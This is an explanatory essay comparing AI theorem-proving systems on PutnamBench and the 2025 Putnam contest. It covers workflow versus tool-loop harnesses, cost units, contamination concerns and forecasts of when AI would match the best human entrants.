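*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest published case for a workflow because it compares different methods using the same model. The system begins with a blueprint, a graph of definitions and unproved lemmas that lead to the theorem. It sends the lemmas to separate provers that work in parallel, and each prover can use only the earlier results that the blueprint lists for its lemma. If a prover fails, it must report whether the lemma looks false or just too hard. The system then rewrites the blueprint, keeping the lemmas it has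 proved.

False lemmas were common, and the provers formally refuted at least one on 292 of the 672 problems. For example, in Putnam 1971 A6 the task is to prove that if n^c is an integer for every positive integer n, then c is a nonnegative integer. The blueprint included a lemma that every nondecreasing integer-valued function satisfying f(ab) = f(a)f(b) is a power, f(n) = n^k. The prover found a counterexample, the function that is always zero, and the next version of the blueprint added the condition f(1) = 1 to the lemma.

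Chung and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model with downloadable weights. With 32 attempts per problem on 200 random PutnamBench problems, it solved 6.5% when it wrote whole proofs without tools and 54.5% when it could call Lean and search Mathlib. Goedel-Architect solved 76.0% with the same model and used fewer tokens than the tool-calling setup. On the full benchmark, it solved 508 problems in one run at $0.44 per problem. Starting some blueprints from informal proofs and allowing up to four runs raised this to 597 at $1.47 per problem.

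Moalla and colleagues replied in October 2026 that the tool loop in this comparison was too weak. Their own harness (the tools and control program around a model), called h1, is also a loop with no prescribed plan. The model edits one Lean file, and every edit returns the current errors and open goals. It can search Mathlib or test a few lines separately at any time. When it submits a proof that fails, a second call to a language model summarizes what has worked and what hasn't, and the model continues from the same file. The model can still split the problem into lemmas, but the harness doesn't require it to.

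With DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 of the 672 problems in single runs, one more than Goedel-Architect's best result with DeepSeek models. The estimated cost was $1.08 per problem, somewhat less than Goedel-Architect's. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 at $9.17 per problem. The team then made eight more attempts at each of the other two, 2021 A6 and the corrected 2013 A5. h1 solved both, though only one attempt at 2021 A6 succeeded. This raised the cost to $17.86 per problem, assuming that the other attempts stop once one succeeds, or $20.99 counting all 16 attempts in full.

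The same model can therefore do well or badly depending on details of the loop that have little to do with mathematics. On a 100-problem sample, with a limit of $20 per problem, Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 18 problems in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. In AxProverBase, the model has to rewrite the whole file after each failure, and 42% of its failed compilations stopped at an invalid library import. h1 avoids this error because its file already imports all of Mathlib. On Putnam 1972 B4, AxProverBase spent $20 on 287 compilations without finding a proof, while h1 found one after 20 edits for 15 cents.

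This is good evidence that comparing a workflow with a poor loop can make the workflow look more necessary than it is. Workflows can still save some money, though. Goedel-Architect reached 508 solves for $0.44, against $0.46 for h1. A later version using Gemini 3.1 Pro and a larger DeepSeek model reached 642 for $5.80 per problem, while h1 cost $6.32 with Gemini alone. Workflows can also finish sooner by running provers in parallel. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that h1 was also carefully engineered, with tools and long prompts written by people.

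Seed-Prover 1.5's elaborate workflow may well have been worthwhile in December 2025, even if a newer model can now manage without one. With Claude Opus 4.5, released shortly before Seed-Prover 1.5, h1 solved 61 of the 100 sample problems at a limit of $20 per problem. With the later Opus 4.8, it solved 99, though not necessarily at the same limit.

### Comparing the results

The table lists the main results, with earlier provers for comparison. Budgets are per problem. Dollar figures are averages unless the table gives a limit.

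| System | Date | Solved | Total | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | July 2024 | 1 | 640 | 10 attempts |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 47 | 657 | 1,024 attempts |
| Seed-Prover, light | July 2025 | 201 | 657 | 8–16 attempts, each with up to 8–16 revisions |
| Seed-Prover, medium | July 2025 | 331 | 657 | 18 H20 GPU-days |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 86 | 644 | 184 attempts, each with two repairs |
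| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 | 660 | 1,840 attempts on average |
| AlphaProof | November 2025 | 56.1% | not given | about 500 TPU-days |
| Aleph, first run | November 2025 | 500 | 660 | $100 limit; $23 per solve |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, agent alone | December 2025 | 359 | 660 | 8 attempts, each with up to 8 rounds |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, full workflow | December 2025 | 580 | 660 | 10 H20 GPU-days |
| Aleph, two runs | December 2025 | 637 | 672 | $54 per solve |
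| Aleph, three runs | January 2026 | 668 | 672 | $68 per solve |
| Goedel-Architect, one run | June 2026 | 508 | 672 | $0.44 |
| Goedel-Architect, informal proofs | June 2026 | 597 | 672 | $1.47, up to four runs |
| Goedel-Architect, Gemini 3.1 Pro | July 2026 | 642 | 672 | $5.80 |
| Aleph, final | August 2026 | 672 | 672 | $74 |
| Humanfia, GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 672 | 672 | $44.50 |
| h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash | October 2026 | 598 | 672 | $1.08 |
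| h1, GPT-5.5, one run | October 2026 | 670 | 672 | $9.17 |
| h1, GPT-5.5, with extra attempts | October 2026 | 672 | 672 | $17.86 |

The budgets use three different units that can't be reliably converted into one another. Attempts are the least consistent unit. Aleph called Lean an average of 2,538 times per problem, and Logical Intelligence described its 668 solves as the result of a single attempt per problem, although it had run the hardest problems three times.

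GPU-days measure hardware use more directly, but an H20 and a TPU do different amounts of work in a day, and the amount also depends on how efficiently the software uses the chip. A GPU-day figure also leaves out training, which matters when comparing a team that trained its own prover with one that paid for access to a general model.

Anyone can understand a cost in dollars, but it depends on what a company charges, which can change without any change in the amount of computation. It also depends on the kind of token. Moalla and colleagues note that an output token can cost 100 times as much as an input token that the provider has already stored. Two systems that process the same number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts.

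Even a single run's average cost depends on how it is calculated. Goedel-Architect's first run cost $294 in total, which averages $0.44 across all 672 problems or $0.58 across the 508 it solved. The average is $0.21 if only the money spent on solved problems is counted. Hilbert's cost is less certain. Its developers did not track the compute for the run that solved 70% of the problems, so Chung and colleagues used the single run that solved 55.9% to estimate a cost of about $244 per problem.

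A fair test of two harnesses would use the same model, the same version of the problems and the same token prices. It would include the cost of every failure and show how many problems each system had solved at each level of spending. A comparison of two models would keep the harness fixed. Moalla and colleagues come closest to a fair test, but their comparison with Goedel-Architect relies on an estimate of how much stored input DeepSeek's model reused, and on costs that Chung and colleagues reported without their token prices. Outsiders cannot run such a test on Aleph or Seed-Prover because neither company has released its system.

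## Do these results show that AI matches the best human entrants?

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). One was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". The 45 researchers who got this question gave AI an even chance of doing so within 33.8 years, or by about 2050. Only one milestone, routinely proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish, had a later date.

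Later surveys gave a much earlier date. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the median answer as 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. (His 2051 is probably a plain median, while the paper on the 2016 survey fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves.) *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, shows the 2023 result for the Putnam only on a chart. But its respondents gave AI at least an even chance of doing 33 of 39 tasks within ten years, including the Putnam, so the date was 2033 at the latest. The change from 2022 to 2023 was not statistically significant.

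The 2027 figure doesn't deserve much weight. In Alexander's table, 16 of the 32 milestones have the same median, five years after the survey. One of them is playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, which AI had already achieved in 2019. Many respondents seem to have picked a round number for anything that sounded hard but possible.

Metaculus' *When will AI be capable of getting a perfect score*, a question on a public forecasting site, concerns a harder goal than matching the best human entrants, who rarely get a perfect score. The winner in 2025 had 110 points out of 120. On 4 June 2026, the estimate from 50 forecasters was 31 August 2027, with a range from June 2026 to December 2031.

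### Why a solve count is not a contest score

Seed-Prover 1.5 and the students who took the Putnam were doing different tasks, so their scores are not directly comparable. The prover solved 87.9% of PutnamBench. The same share of the Putnam's 120 points is about 105, which would have tied for second place in 2025.

Entrants have an average of half an hour for each new problem. They read the problem in English, find the answer themselves if one is required, and write an informal proof for human graders. Provers on PutnamBench receive formal statements of old problems, sometimes with the answer filled in, and they usually have far more time. *Seed-Prover 1.5* shows the system still solving additional problems in the 53rd hour of its search. Aleph's average proof took about six hours, the length of the whole contest.

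PutnamBench also leaves out much of the contest's geometry, and the Seed-Prover team considers the benchmark's problems easier on average than those on the 2024 exam.

Partial credit makes only a small difference to the comparison, because Lean gives no credit for half a proof and Putnam graders usually give very little. Each problem is worth ten points, and the Mathematical Association of America's *Announcement of Winners* (2026) lists how many of the top 507 students received each mark in 2025. Of the 3,556 solutions these students submitted, only 15 got a mark from 4 to 7. Graders apparently gave 8 or more to proofs that were essentially complete and 3 or less to almost everything else.

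### Had the models seen the solutions?

People have published informal solutions to old Putnam problems, and a language model's internet training data probably includes many of them. The PutnamBench paper pointed out that models had no formal proofs to copy when the benchmark was released.

This rules out copying a Lean proof, but a model could still use an idea memorized from a published solution. In 1988 B1, for example, only routine algebra remains once x, y and z are chosen. The problem may be worse for systems that start from an informal proof, such as Seed-Prover 1.5, because a published solution would supply that proof.

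However, GPT-4o's training data probably included many of the same solutions, and the model still solved only 1988 B1. Exposure to the ideas was clearly not enough for a model that could barely write Lean. It is harder to tell from old problems how much that exposure helped the much stronger provers of 2025.

### The 2025 contest

The contest of 6 December 2025 was a better test, because its problems were new to the systems that attempted them at the time.

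Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the contest and the other four in the following days. The company's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* describes it as an autonomous system of several agents. All twelve Lean proofs are public and pass SafeVerify.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven problems within nine hours and failed on A5. ByteDance allowed it up to 40 H20 GPU-days per problem, four times its limit on PutnamBench, and ran more of the search in parallel to save time. Using 40 GPU-days in nine hours would take about 107 chips working on a single problem.

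Numina-Lean-Agent has also solved all twelve.

The table compares the first two systems with the top 507 students, giving the number of students who got 10 out of 10 on each problem and the hours each prover took.

| Problem | Students with full marks | AxiomProver, hours | Seed-Prover 1.5, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 412 | 1.8 | 1 |
| A2 | 258 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| A3 | 140 | 2.8 | 2 |
| A4 | 6 | 1.8 | 4 |
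| A5 | 19 | 8.6, after the contest | not solved |
| A6 | 6 | 4.3, after the contest | 4 |
| B1 | 432 | 4.5 | 9 |
| B2 | 237 | 1.1 | 6 |
| B3 | 297 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B4 | 30 | 1.9, after the contest | 2 |
| B5 | 16 | 5.9 | 4 |
| B6 | 12 | 8.2, after the contest | 3 |

The problems that were hardest for students were not always the ones that took the provers longest. More of these students got full marks on B1 than on any other problem, but of the problems Seed-Prover 1.5 solved, B1 took the longest. Only six students got full marks on A4, which AxiomProver solved in under two hours.

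If graders gave ten points for each Lean proof, AxiomProver's eight solutions would be worth 80 points and Seed-Prover 1.5's eleven would be worth 110. The five Putnam Fellows, the highest individual scorers, had 110, 105, 102, 100 and 99 points. A score of 80 ranked 19th among 4,329 participants, and 110 would have tied for first. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the average was about 10 and the median was 2. AxiomProver's 80 would therefore have been exceptional for a student, but well below any Fellow's score.

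Seed-Prover 1.5 had three more hours than the students and needed them only for B1. If it had stopped after six hours, it would have had ten solutions and 100 points, enough to tie for fourth place.

Even this cutoff is generous, because students have only three hours for each half of the exam. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved only six problems in three hours or less, which would be worth 60 points and 64th place. It also worked on several problems at once, since the times for its eleven solutions add up to 36 hours. More chips might have made it faster, so its result under a strict time limit depends partly on how much hardware the developer uses.

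AxiomProver's times are harder to interpret. Axiom Math counts B5 among the problems solved by the end of the contest but lists its time as 5.9 hours, nearly twice the length of the B session. AxiomProver solved B4 after the contest, although the listed time is under two hours, so the times may leave out earlier failed attempts.

Whoever translates the problems into Lean does some of the entrant's work. Seed-Prover 1.5 started from Lean statements, so the translation from English was already done. Axiom Math does not say who wrote the statements for AxiomProver, or whether those statements included the answers to problems that ask for one.

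Seed-Prover 1.5 also had tools that students do not get. The most useful was probably Lean, which caught mistakes along the way, whereas a student may build the rest of a proof on an early mistake.

Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 92% of the contest's new problems, compared with 88% of older problems. This is some evidence that it didn't rely heavily on solutions in its training data, because its success rate should then have fallen on the new problems. But there were only twelve new problems, so each one changes the rate by eight percentage points, and the larger budget could have hidden a fall.

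Newer models can't repeat this test on the same exam, because its twelve problems are now in PutnamBench and anyone can download AxiomProver's proofs. The original argument that there are no formal proofs to copy no longer holds for these problems.

### Systems that write proofs in English

Some AI systems do the same task as the students, reading a problem in English and writing an informal proof. The best-known Putnam result of this kind belongs to DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025. *Seed-Prover 1.5* calls DeepSeekMath-V2's performance on the 2024 exam near-perfect, and the score usually reported is 118 out of 120. Students averaged 8 points on that exam, and half scored 2 or lower, according to the Harvard Gazette's *It just feels good when you solve the hard problems*.

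If the score of 118 is right, DeepSeekMath-V2 lost only two points on the exam. It had no help from a translator and had to find the answers itself. However, an informal score depends on who grades the proofs, and a strict grader can take off several points for a gap that another would overlook. The exam was also almost a year old when DeepSeek released the model, and solutions had been public for most of that time. As with the PutnamBench scores, the model may have relied on solutions it had memorized.

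The Seed-Prover team concluded instead that formal provers had fallen far behind informal ones, contrasting DeepSeekMath-V2's score with AlphaProof's 56% on PutnamBench, an easier set of problems. On this view, Lean results can understate how well AI would do in the actual contest, because a lot of the effort goes into writing proofs that Lean accepts. AxiomProver's twelve proofs, for example, range from 340 to 2,054 lines.

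### Has AI reached the milestone?

One argument for yes is that the surveys' Putnam milestone limits neither computing power nor training data. The Go milestone, by contrast, requires AI to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were also forecasting when a task would become "feasible", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

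By that standard, the evidence from late 2025 is strong. Seed-Prover 1.5 produced proofs worth 110 points on an exam it could not have seen, or 100 points with a six-hour limit. DeepSeekMath-V2 showed that a model could handle the English version of the task. A leading laboratory could surely have combined the two within a year, for instance by having one model write the proofs in English and using Lean to check the doubtful steps. Systems have also improved a lot since then, as h1's nearly perfect run on PutnamBench shows.

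The argument against relying on formal results alone is that nobody graded them as contest entries. Converting Lean proofs into 110 points assumes that the formal statements were faithful and that the system found any required answers itself. It also ignores the time taken beyond the contest limit. Near the top of the ranking, losing one problem because its answer was supplied or it was finished late could change the result. In 2025, ten solutions would have tied for fourth place, but nine would have scored 90 points, which ranked seventh and was not enough for a Fellowship.

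A single exam is also a small sample, with only twelve problems. The best human entrants can do well under exam conditions on whatever problems they are given, but a prover that does well one year might struggle in a year with more geometry.

These objections are good reasons not to call Seed-Prover 1.5 a Putnam Fellow, but weaker reasons to think the milestone was still out of reach. The missing steps were reading the problem, finding the answer and writing the proof in English, and language models were already better at those than at Lean. By the end of 2025, the milestone was probably feasible in the surveys' sense, about 25 years earlier than the researchers expected in 2016.
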